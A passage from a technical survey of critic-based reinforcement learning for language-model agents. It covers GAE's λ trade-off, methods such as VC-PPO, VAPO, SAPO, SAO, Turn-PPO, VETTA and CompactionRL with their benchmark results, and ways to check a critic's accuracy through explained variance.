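The two forms are equal because the predictions in between cancel. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of these estimates. In the form that Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the k-step estimate has a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and the estimate that reaches the end of the episode gets all the weight that is left. A TD error j steps ahead appears in every estimate that looks more than j steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to λʲ. The average is therefore

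Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

and the sum stops at the end of the episode. If γ is below 1, γλ takes the place of λ. The easiest way to compute the sum is backwards from the last action, using Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁.

At λ = 0.5, for example, the repair gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70, and the wrong edit gets −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.15.

| Action | Prediction before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
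| Opens the right file | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.13 | +0.5 |
| Makes a wrong edit | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.15 | +0.3 |
| Notices and repairs the edit | 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.70 | +0.8 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.2 |

At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the action. The agent succeeded, so the wrong edit gets an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, and training again reinforces it in this episode. The edit's advantage changes sign at a λ of about 0.68.

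### The trade-off in λ

The +0.3 is noise rather than a systematic error. After the wrong edit the agent succeeds one time in five, so at λ = 1 the edit gets +0.3 in one episode and −0.7 in the other four, which averages to the true advantage of −0.5. With an accurate critic, λ = 0 gives −0.5 every time, so a low λ can reveal the mistake from a single episode.

At λ = 1, the critic is little more than a baseline whose value changes during the episode. This still improves on a group average, which stays at 0.5 throughout. At this setting, an inaccurate prediction adds noise but no bias, as with any baseline.

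When λ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the update. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 after the wrong edit instead of 0.2. With λ = 0, the edit then gets positive credit in every episode, and more data doesn't help unless the critic improves. An error in the next prediction enters the advantage with a weight of 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.95 the same error of 0.7 adds only 0.035, and the edit's average credit is still about −0.47. The risk at this setting comes from many predictions being wrong in the same direction.

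Wei and colleagues measured both bias and noise in policy updates on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They used about two million episodes to estimate the true policy gradient, then compared it with the updates from PPO and GRPO. At every checkpoint from update 500 onward, PPO's average update was less closely aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, but PPO's updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The versions that relied most on the critic lost more accuracy as training went on. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the best λ depends partly on how many episodes the developer can collect per update.

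### The collapse on long reasoning, early 2025

Many PPO implementations used λ = 0.95, a default from simulated robots and Atari games. In language-model training, λ usually applies per token, so the TD error that contains the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token written 100 tokens earlier. If the coding agent starts its repair 100 tokens after its wrong edit, λ = 0.95 per token is close to λ = 0 per action, and the edit gets almost no direct credit or blame for what the repair achieves.

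*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) compares PPO with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and came close to it at λ = 1.0. The DeepSeek team counted this sensitivity to λ as a further disadvantage of PPO, because tuning it takes extra training runs.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, a March 2025 paper by Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, gave a more detailed diagnosis. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with standard PPO on competition mathematics, its answers became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced this to two faults in the critic.

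The first was its starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished answers, so it tends to give incomplete text a low score, especially text that stops early. When it is used as a critic, its predictions rise through the response even if the policy has made no progress. Each small rise is a positive TD error, and earlier tokens are credited with more of these errors, so training favoured early tokens regardless of their content. The researchers blame this pattern for the shorter answers, and cite as evidence that the collapse disappeared once they pretrained the critic on responses from a frozen policy, with the observed reward as the target.

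The second fault was in the critic's training target. In standard PPO, the same λ sets both the policy's advantages and the critic's target, which is the advantage plus the old prediction. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token contains almost none of the final reward and consists mostly of the critic's own predictions. The critic's predictions at the start of a response can therefore stay wrong for a long time.

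Their method, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic and uses separate settings: λ = 1.0 for the critic's target and a lower λ for the policy. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The policy's λ still mattered when the critic's was fixed at 1.0:

| Policy λ | AIME score |
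|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

This differs from DeepSeek's result, where a λ of 1.0 beat 0.95, probably because DeepSeek's PPO used a single λ for both the critic and the policy. Raising it to 1.0 would then also have corrected the critic's target. Once that target is sound, the policy can benefit from a λ slightly below 1.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy update. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction used as the baseline. When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes later predictions, and errors in them bias the update.

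Another ByteDance paper, *VAPO* (2025), followed in April. Its main addition was a policy λ that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), which this formula sets equal to αl. With the paper's α of 0.05, GAE's lookahead is about 5% of the response, whatever its length. This makes λ 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one.

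The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024 with the base model Qwen2.5-32B, against 50% for DAPO, which has no critic, and 5% for standard PPO. The critic's training mattered, since removing one component at a time lowered the score to 11% without value pretraining, 33% without separate λ settings and 45% without the length-dependent λ. Part of the ten-point lead over DAPO is unrelated to the critic, because an extra loss that imitates correct answers added about six points. As *VAPO* notes, the earlier Open-Reasoner-Zero project had also kept a critic and used observed returns instead of GAE, but only matched methods without a critic.

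### How much weight the final reward keeps

Researchers still use the length-dependent formula, but now with a much larger α. For a long response, the final TD error has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, almost regardless of length.

| α | Where | Weight of the final TD error at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | about 0.0000002% |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues | 0.005% |
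| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 8% |
| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 14% |
| 1.5 | Wei and colleagues | 51% |

With VAPO's setting, early tokens get practically no direct credit from the final reward, so they depend on the critic. The critic can guide them only because it is trained on the observed reward at every token. This is probably why removing value pretraining or the separate λ hurt performance so much.

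Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low λ for language models in general, because it biases training. They use λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. In the control tasks of Wei and colleagues, λ = 1 and α = 1.5 gave results within 0.004 of each other on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

Some results, however, favor λ below 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO runs on four to eight problems were unstable or slow at λ = 1 and stable at lower settings. Training on so few problems is very unusual, so this is weak evidence about ordinary runs, though it agrees with VC-PPO's finding that the policy learns faster with λ a little below 1.

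The most systematic study is by Qi and colleagues, who changed one part of PPO at a time while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already sometimes solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on these problems. Standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. They fixed this by replacing PPO's clip, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, with one that limits the absolute change in probability. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, but they kept that value as a stress test because it lets the critic's errors reach the policy.

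The critic's ordinary value head could output any number, and it produced values far outside the range from 0 to 1, which are impossible for a chance of success. Passing the output through a scaled arctangent kept it within the range of possible rewards and made training stable. Using the observed reward as the critic's target, as in VC-PPO, made training faster and steadier. With both changes, the model fitted the training problems fastest at a fixed policy λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition soon declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning, and α = 0.4 was the best compromise.

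Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from value pretraining on the small problem set, which seems to conflict with VAPO's fall from 60% to 11% without it. One possible reason is that VAPO's critic started as a reward model and had to unlearn a systematic error that a critic copied from the language model doesn't have. Qi and colleagues still pretrained the critic for 15 iterations in their larger mathematics experiments.

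Pretraining an agent's critic can take many episodes. Wei and colleagues trained an agent to do tasks in a computer terminal and pretrained its critic for 250 updates of 64 episodes each, or up to 16,000 episodes in total. In their smallest run, they then trained the policy on 25,600 episodes. The policy learns nothing during pretraining, but a developer can reuse the critic in several runs that start from the same policy.

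After pretraining, the critic has to keep adapting as the policy changes. Developers usually give it a higher learning rate than the policy. The critic's rate is twice the policy's in *VAPO* and ten times the policy's in small-scale tests by Qi and colleagues. SAO, a method for agents, also gives the critic extra updates.

### The cost of a second model, and SAPO

A critic about as large as the policy needs its own weights, gradients and optimiser state (the running record the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the critic also has to process every episode to make its predictions and then update its own parameters.

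A critic does not generate text, and generation uses the largest share of compute in training an agent. In the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. A critic therefore adds much less compute than its size suggests. At the largest batch size, where GRPO and two versions of PPO reached similar scores, GRPO needed 18–29% less compute than PPO.

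*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the second model but keeps the learned values. It reserves two entries in the policy's vocabulary that the policy can never write. At any point in the text, the model gives each entry a raw score, or logit, as it does for ordinary tokens. The predicted value is the difference between the two logits, multiplied by a constant. SAPO computes this value before each of the agent's messages to estimate V(s), and after each message to estimate Q(s, a). It uses only V, not Q, to compute advantages, with a version of GAE that counts turns instead of tokens. The model also learns from predicting Q, whose target is the reward for the turn plus the discounted Q at the next turn.

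One model has to learn two jobs with the same parameters, and each can interfere with the other. The final reward in these experiments is 10, so predicting it directly would require a large difference between the two logits. SAPO divides the targets by 10 during training and scales the predictions back up to compute advantages. Without this scaling, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 94.6% to 80.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the Q predictions lowered success by 2.4 and 4.9 percentage points, respectively.

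Liang and colleagues compared SAPO with PPO and GRPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, with three random seeds per result. PPO used a separate critic and the same turn-level GAE as SAPO.

| Model size | Task | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
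| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 14 billion | ALFWorld | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| 14 billion | WebShop | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

SAPO matched PPO within about two percentage points everywhere, and both did clearly better than GRPO. SAPO used 15–36% less peak GPU memory than PPO, in one case 90 gigabytes instead of 139, and took about 23% less time per training iteration on ALFWorld. Each message in these tasks has at most 512 tokens, and an episode has at most 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. It is unclear whether one set of parameters can still both act as the policy and predict values in coding episodes of 100,000 tokens, because values are harder to predict there and the value loss may disturb the policy more.

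## Computing advantages across tool calls, turns and summarised histories

Three features of software repair and terminal tasks affect how a developer can compute advantages. Tools produce much of the text in an episode, episodes vary greatly in length, and the agent has to continue from a summary when its history outgrows the model's context window.

### Skipping the tool output

When a coding agent runs a test suite, the log may be thousands of tokens long. Training excludes those tokens from the policy's loss because the policy did not generate them. The critic still takes them as input, and GAE has to connect the last token of the agent's command to the first token of its next message.

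The simplest implementation treats every token in the log as a step. Each token then adds its own TD error, and λ further reduces the weight of later ones. At λ = 0.9999 per token, 20,000 tokens of tool output reduce the weight of a later TD error to about 14%, and the agent's own tokens reduce it further.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, connect the agent's messages directly. Let x be the last token of one message and y the first token of the next. Their formula is

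δₓ = rₓ + γV(y) − V(x)

Aₓ = δₓ + γλA_y

Within a message, GAE works as usual. Between messages, the tool output counts as no steps at all, whatever its length.

The formula removes the critic's errors at tokens inside the log, and the extra shrinkage. Hou and colleagues write that it filters out the randomness of the environment, but this is only partly true. The critic computes V(y) with the log in its context, so a lucky test result still raises V(y), and the command still gets the credit. At γ = λ = 1, the formula doesn't change the advantages, because the predictions inside the log cancel anyway.

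### Waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, the policy generates a whole batch of episodes before each update, so a few slow episodes can leave most of the GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting some GPUs generate episodes while others update the policy. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes an asynchronous system built on slime, the company's open-source training framework.

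The drawback is policy lag. By the time an episode reaches the trainer, the trainer has already updated the policy, so the episode comes from an older version. PPO's ratio ρ between new and old probabilities corrects for this only while the two versions remain similar.

A group baseline adds to the lag because it needs the scores of all the episodes in the group. Suppose eight attempts at one bug start together and take 10, 12, 15, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 90 minutes, and the policy updates every five minutes. With a critic, the trainer could use each attempt as soon as it finishes, so it could use the first one two updates after it began. With a group baseline, the trainer has to wait for the last attempt, and by then the policy has had 18 updates. The average lag for the eight attempts rises from about 5 updates to 18.

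Training on single episodes removes the waiting, but the 90-minute attempt is still 18 updates old because lag builds up while a long episode is running.

### SAO

Hou and colleagues published single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO) in July 2026. SAO trains on each episode as soon as it ends. It runs only one episode per prompt, so it has no group to average over and depends on a critic.

SAO also changes how the update handles old episodes. The generating GPUs may load new weights several times during a long episode, so different tokens can come from different versions of the policy. Storing all those versions would be impractical, so SAO records each token's probability when the agent writes it, and computes ρ as the current probability divided by the recorded one. If ρ falls outside a fixed band, SAO excludes the token from the update. The band is 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments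 and 0.2 to 4 in the coding experiments.

PPO's ordinary clip is more permissive than SAO's rule when a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely. If the token is eight times as likely as before, PPO keeps it in the update with eight times the usual weight, while SAO drops it. This difference seems to matter a great deal for stability. GRPO with an ordinary clip collapsed after about 160 updates and VAPO after about 90, but GRPO trained stably with SAO's rule. Comparing SAO with GRPO is therefore informative when both use that rule.

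The remaining changes concern the critic:

- It gets two updates for every policy update.
- Its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, stay frozen during reinforcement learning. In pilot runs the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from these layers. The critic still trains its mixture-of-experts layers, which pass each token through a few of many small networks.
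- It gets value pretraining on a much larger set of data. Hou and colleagues call the critic's poor starting point a major bottleneck, though their ablations do not vary the amount of pretraining.

The critic's target is the observed return (λ = 1), and the policy uses VAPO's length-dependent λ with α = 1.5. The experiments train Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The model can run Python as it reasons in the mathematics tasks, and it repairs software in up to 300 turns in the coding tasks.

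| Benchmark | Before RL | GRPO, same clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.2% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 27.0% | 29.8% |

SAO leads on all five benchmarks, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. These margins are modest. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, 3.8 points is about one problem, though the score is an average over 16 evaluation runs. On SWE-bench Verified, 2.8 points is 14 of 500 tasks. The two methods performed about equally until about 400 updates, so a shorter experiment might have found no difference.

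The ablations suggest that the critic has to be a good one:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO with its ordinary clip | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last 8 rewards, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

SAO does slightly worse than GRPO on BeyondAIME with only one critic update, and worse than GRPO on AIME 2025 with the attention layers unfrozen. A developer who replaces a group baseline with a critic may therefore gain nothing without additional critic updates and frozen attention layers.

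### Different prompts in the batch

SAO and GRPO both train on 128 episodes at a time, but SAO uses one episode from each of 128 prompts, while GRPO uses eight from each of 16. The greater variety of prompts could explain part of SAO's lead, regardless of how good its critic is or how much lag it avoids. A run with a critic on 16 prompts and eight episodes each would help separate these effects, but Hou and colleagues report no such run.

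There is some evidence that training on a wider variety of prompts helps PPO. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the simulated store WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With the number of episodes fixed, PPO did best with one episode per prompt. They think the variety stops the critic from overfitting to particular tasks. When GRPO's training was stable, it did better with more episodes per prompt, because its baseline needs them.

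But variety is probably not the whole explanation. The run in the last row of the ablation table also used a single episode per prompt, and the model performed about as well as it had before reinforcement learning. The control is imperfect because the eight rewards in its average come from older versions of the policy. On Sokoban, Li, Zhou and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same mix of 32 puzzles with 16 episodes each, and only GRPO's training crashed.

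Some settings don't allow a group of attempts at the same task, because a person who asks an agent for help will usually see only one. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. They compared SAO with a baseline equal to the average of the last 128 rewards, and SAO recovered faster after each change. If the success rate suddenly drops from 90% to 10%, the old average of 0.9 gives each rare success an advantage of only +0.1 and each failure −0.9, which makes the updates very noisy until the old rewards leave the window. A critic can adjust sooner if it keeps training.

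### One value per token or one per turn

SAO's critic predicts a value at every token the agent writes. SAPO instead treats a whole message as one action and gives it one advantage, as the earlier method ArCHer did with its critic.

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that per-token values suit agents poorly because each new state adds one token within a message but a whole block of tool output between messages. They think this mixture pushes the critic towards average predictions. Their method, Turn-PPO, takes the critic's value at the last token before the agent starts a message and again just before its next message. It uses the difference to compute the TD error for the whole message. It also clips each message as a whole, using the product of its tokens' ratios.

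Average rewards in their experiments were:

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO per token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO beats token-level PPO by a small margin on WebShop and a fairly large one on Sokoban. But the two versions also differ in γ and λ. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept both at 1 for token-level PPO, because anything lower made the early tokens "effectively invisible". Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so it could use the critic's later predictions. A length-dependent λ would have let token-level PPO use them too. The two versions also clip differently, so we can't tell from these results how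 much of the gain comes from using turns instead of tokens.

SAO's appendix reports the opposite result. After 400 updates, the versions scored as follows:

| Version of SAO | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| One value per token | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| One value per turn, from the last token | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| One value per turn, averaged over its tokens | 85.8% | 60.5% |

All three versions set λ by length in tokens or turns, so the difference in λ that affects the Turn-PPO comparison is mostly absent here. Hou and colleagues conclude that assigning credit per token gives a finer signal, which matters for the steps within long reasoning.

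SAO's turn-level versions may have a problem, though. Turn-PPO reads the value before the agent acts, whereas the formula in SAO's appendix reads it from the tokens of the turn itself, so the last-token version reads it when the message is essentially complete. In the coding-agent example from the earlier sections, the value is 0.7 before the wrong edit, 0.2 by the end of it, and 0.8 by the end of the repair. The last-token version subtracts 0.2 from 0.8 and gives the wrong edit +0.6, which is the credit that belongs to the repair. Turn-PPO subtracts 0.7 from 0.2 and gives the edit −0.5.

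This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. It may have hurt the turn-level versions, but it is probably not the full explanation. Averaging over the turn's tokens should reduce the problem, since some of those tokens come before the mistake, but the version that does this scored lowest.

### Combining both levels

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, published in October, provide a more direct comparison. One of their baselines uses values per token and skips tool output, as SAO does. Another is Turn-PPO. VETTA itself trains a critic with two outputs, one for the value before each message and one for the value before each token, and combines the two advantages:

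A = A_turn + w · (A_token − average of A_token over the message)

Because the average is subtracted, the second term sums to zero over the message. The turn's advantage therefore sets the message's total credit, and the token values only affect how that credit is divided among the tokens. The weight w controls how unequal the shares are.

| Task | Per token | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only at the end | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
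| Sokoban, rewards along the way | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-PPO does far better than per-token values here, but the order reverses on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the version with per-token values succeeded 74.8% of the time there, close to VETTA's 76.0%. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Turn-PPO was the better of the two baselines, at 94.3% against VETTA's 95.5%.

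Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with SAO. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, each message has at most 512 tokens and ends in one command. In Sokoban, the command is a move. The choice of command is the decision that matters, so using one value per message loses little. In SAO's mathematics tasks, a single message can contain a long argument with several separate decisions, so one value per message has the same weakness as one score for a whole episode.

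VETTA's own ablations are less conclusive. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop and a critic trained on both turn and token values, the turn advantage alone gave a success rate of 59.8% and the token advantage alone 67.4%. Adding the two with the same weight w gave 55.0%, and VETTA's formula gave 72.8%. But when the critic learned only the kind of value that the policy used, the ranking of turn and token advantages reversed, with turn advantages reaching 68.0% and token advantages 44.8%.

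The best w also depends on the task. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. Chen and colleagues chose w separately for each benchmark, which gives VETTA an advantage over methods without this setting. Their error bars come from sampling the same trained model several times, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs. Differences of a few points, such as the one between VETTA and Turn-PPO on ScienceWorld, may not mean much.

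A smaller critic can save computing time whether advantages are computed across tool calls, turns or summarised histories. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the text models. Compared with a full-depth critic, this cut the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success rates went up. The critic's share of each training step fell from about a quarter to about 4%. It is unclear whether two layers are enough to judge a half-finished software repair.

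### When a summary replaces the history

Context compaction lets an agent work beyond its context window. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of its window remain. It then continues from the original system prompt, the summary and the exact text of its last two turns. It can do this up to three times in an episode.

The agent's later actions depend on what the summary keeps. Li, Hou and colleagues tested this by keeping the same agent and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. In one failed episode, the summary listed an old database error as current, although a later test had passed, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. CompactionRL therefore trains the summaries together with the agent's other outputs, using the final task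 reward.

Compaction also slows group baselines, because attempts at the same task may need different numbers of summaries. CompactionRL follows SAO in using one episode per prompt and a critic that is updated twice for each policy update.

Summarising an agent's history splits the episode into stretches with separate contexts. Training treats each stretch as a segment, and each summary as a segment too. The simplest approach places the final reward at the end of every segment and runs GAE inside each one. The advantage at the last token of the first segment is then the full difference between the final reward and the predicted value, as though the task had ended there, even though the agent may have written tens of thousands of tokens since. Early work therefore gets too much credit or blame for what happened later.

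CompactionRL multiplies each segment's advantages by a correction factor:

A = (γλ)ᴺ · A_segment

where N is the number of trained tokens that come after the segment. Suppose an episode has 30,000 trained tokens and 20,000 of them come after the first segment. With γ = 1, α = 1.5 and λ set from the whole episode,

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × 30,000) = 1 − 1/45,000

λ²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−20,000/45,000) ≈ 0.64

The first segment's advantages therefore shrink by about a third. The size of this reduction depends heavily on which length is used to set λ, and Li, Hou and colleagues specify only the "response length". If λ were set from the first segment's 10,000 tokens instead, the factor would be about 0.26.

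They describe the correction as an approximation, chosen so that the segments can still run in parallel. GAE over the whole episode reduces the weight of distant TD errors only, while the correction factor also reduces the weight of nearby ones. If the coding agent makes its wrong edit in the first segment and the critic's value estimate drops immediately, the correction changes the resulting TD error from −0.5 to −0.32. In effect, the agent learns more slowly from everything it does early in the episode.

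GAE over the whole episode would also compare the value just before a summary with the value just after the agent restarts from it. If the summary left out an important file path and the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.4 as a result, the summary would directly receive a TD error of −0.4. CompactionRL has no TD error across that boundary, so it has to learn from final results which summaries work.

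The approximation still helped in the experiments. These used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with compaction switched on in every test:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO, with a group baseline | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| No correction factor | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| No training on the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
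| Loss not averaged over tokens | 60.0% | 21.3% |

SUPO, an earlier method, also trains the summaries but uses GRPO, so all the segments of an episode get the same advantage. CompactionRL beat it by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. The SWE-bench Verified tests used a sample of 200 tasks, so the 4.6-point difference is about nine tasks.

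The comparison is fairer than SAO's in one respect, because neither method saw a wider range of tasks overall. Both trained on the same 1,405 prompts and ran about eight episodes per prompt over the whole of training. CompactionRL also used slightly less computing time despite having a critic, with 1,472 GPU-hours against 1,600.

CompactionRL's gain depends on how the loss weights different segments (last row of the table) as well as on the critic. Averaging the loss per segment gives summary tokens far more weight than tokens in the working segments, because summaries are much shorter. It also gives more weight to episodes with more summaries. CompactionRL instead averages over all the tokens in the batch. Without this change, it scored below SUPO on SWE-bench Verified, even with the critic and correction factor.

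The gain also did not carry over fully to agents that work without summaries. With a 160,000-token window and no compaction, the trained model scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while the same base model scored 64.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a window of that length.

### GLM-5.2

According to both papers, Z.ai used their methods to train GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. The company's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists its context window as a million tokens. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that earlier GLM models used GRPO and that the team switched to PPO with a critic because compaction splits attempts into pieces.

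GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 62.0% for GLM-5.1, and 62.1% against 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro. We cannot tell from these gains how much the critic helped, because Z.ai also changed the architecture and extended the context window. The controlled comparisons with GRPO used models with 30 and 106 billion parameters.

SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had also trained its next release, GLM-5.3, with slime and SAO. The model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after pretraining, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose to 88.2%. Since both releases used SAO, adopting the method can't explain the difference between them. Z.ai also built new practice environments for GLM-5.3, including some exercises that took days to complete.

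## Checking whether a critic's estimates are accurate

SAO's ablations showed that an agent trained with a poorly trained critic can perform worse than one trained with a group average. Developers therefore check a critic's predictions before and during training. The checks that need little compute reuse finished episodes, while a more compute-intensive check restarts the agent many times from the same point.

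### Explained variance

Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

R is an episode's final reward, and V is the critic's prediction of it at some point during that episode. If four episodes end with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the variance of R is 0.25.

| Predictions | R − V | Variance of R − V | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
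| 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.065 | 0.74 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | +0.8, +0.7, −0.7, −0.8 | 0.565 | −1.26 |

At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, so Venkatraman and colleagues treat EV as a direct measure of the noise a critic removes. The advantages have 26% of the raw rewards' variance with the first critic and 226% with the third, which ranks the episodes backwards.

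Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove that zero is the boundary between a critic that reduces noise and one that adds it. They split the final reward into the true value at that point and the luck of the rest of the episode, which gives

EV = (variance of the true values − variance of the critic's errors) / variance of the rewards

Explained variance (EV) is negative when the critic's errors vary more than the values it has to predict, in which case a constant baseline would be less noisy. This result assumes that the errors are unrelated to the random variation in returns. The assumption no longer holds once the critic has trained on the same episodes, so EV has to use predictions made before the update.

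Pan and colleagues also added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on FrozenLake, a grid game with an element of chance. The agent's performance fell steadily as the noise grew. Their method, EVPO, computes EV for each prompt's group of episodes and uses the critic where EV is positive and the group's average otherwise. Its best success rate on Sokoban was 60.4%, compared with 45.5% for the best of four other methods. On mathematics, the figures were 41.6% and 38.5%. Raising or lowering the threshold from zero reduced the scores. However, the EV of one small group is a noisy estimate, and the paper gives no bound on how often its sign is wrong.

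*T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, points out that averaging EV values computed separately on each GPU gives a biased figure. In the example above, a GPU that held only the two successes would have no variance to explain. A constant error also doesn't affect EV. If every prediction in the first row were 0.2 lower, EV would still be 0.74, even though the critic's estimates would be too low everywhere.

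### The prompt-difficulty blind spot

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that has learned only which tasks are easy predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every token of an episode. The variance of these predictions is 0.16 and the variance of the rewards is 0.25, so the critic's EV is 0.64. But because its prediction stays the same throughout an episode, all its TD errors are zero except the last, and it cannot distinguish the coding agent's wrong edit from the repair.

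Such a critic is still useful when the agent attempts each task only once. It adds little when a group baseline is available, because the baseline already removes the effect of difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a critic can misjudge how hard a prompt is, while a group baseline avoids this error because all the attempts in a group faced the same prompt.

Pan and colleagues compute EV within each prompt's group. This critic scores 0 on that measure because it gives every attempt at a prompt the same prediction. But a critic can score well without following the steps, for example by recognising early which attempts look promising and then predicting the same number to the end. Li and colleagues, in their work on flat predictions, found a pattern of this kind in ordinary PPO. Over training, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating correct responses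 from incorrect ones, while the share of variation in its predictions that lay within responses shrank. Only the critic's error on changes in value within a response shows whether it can assign credit to steps.

A high EV doesn't guarantee that the policy performs well either. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one variant of PPO had an EV above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had collapsed. Perhaps a policy's results are easier to predict when it fails consistently on certain tasks.

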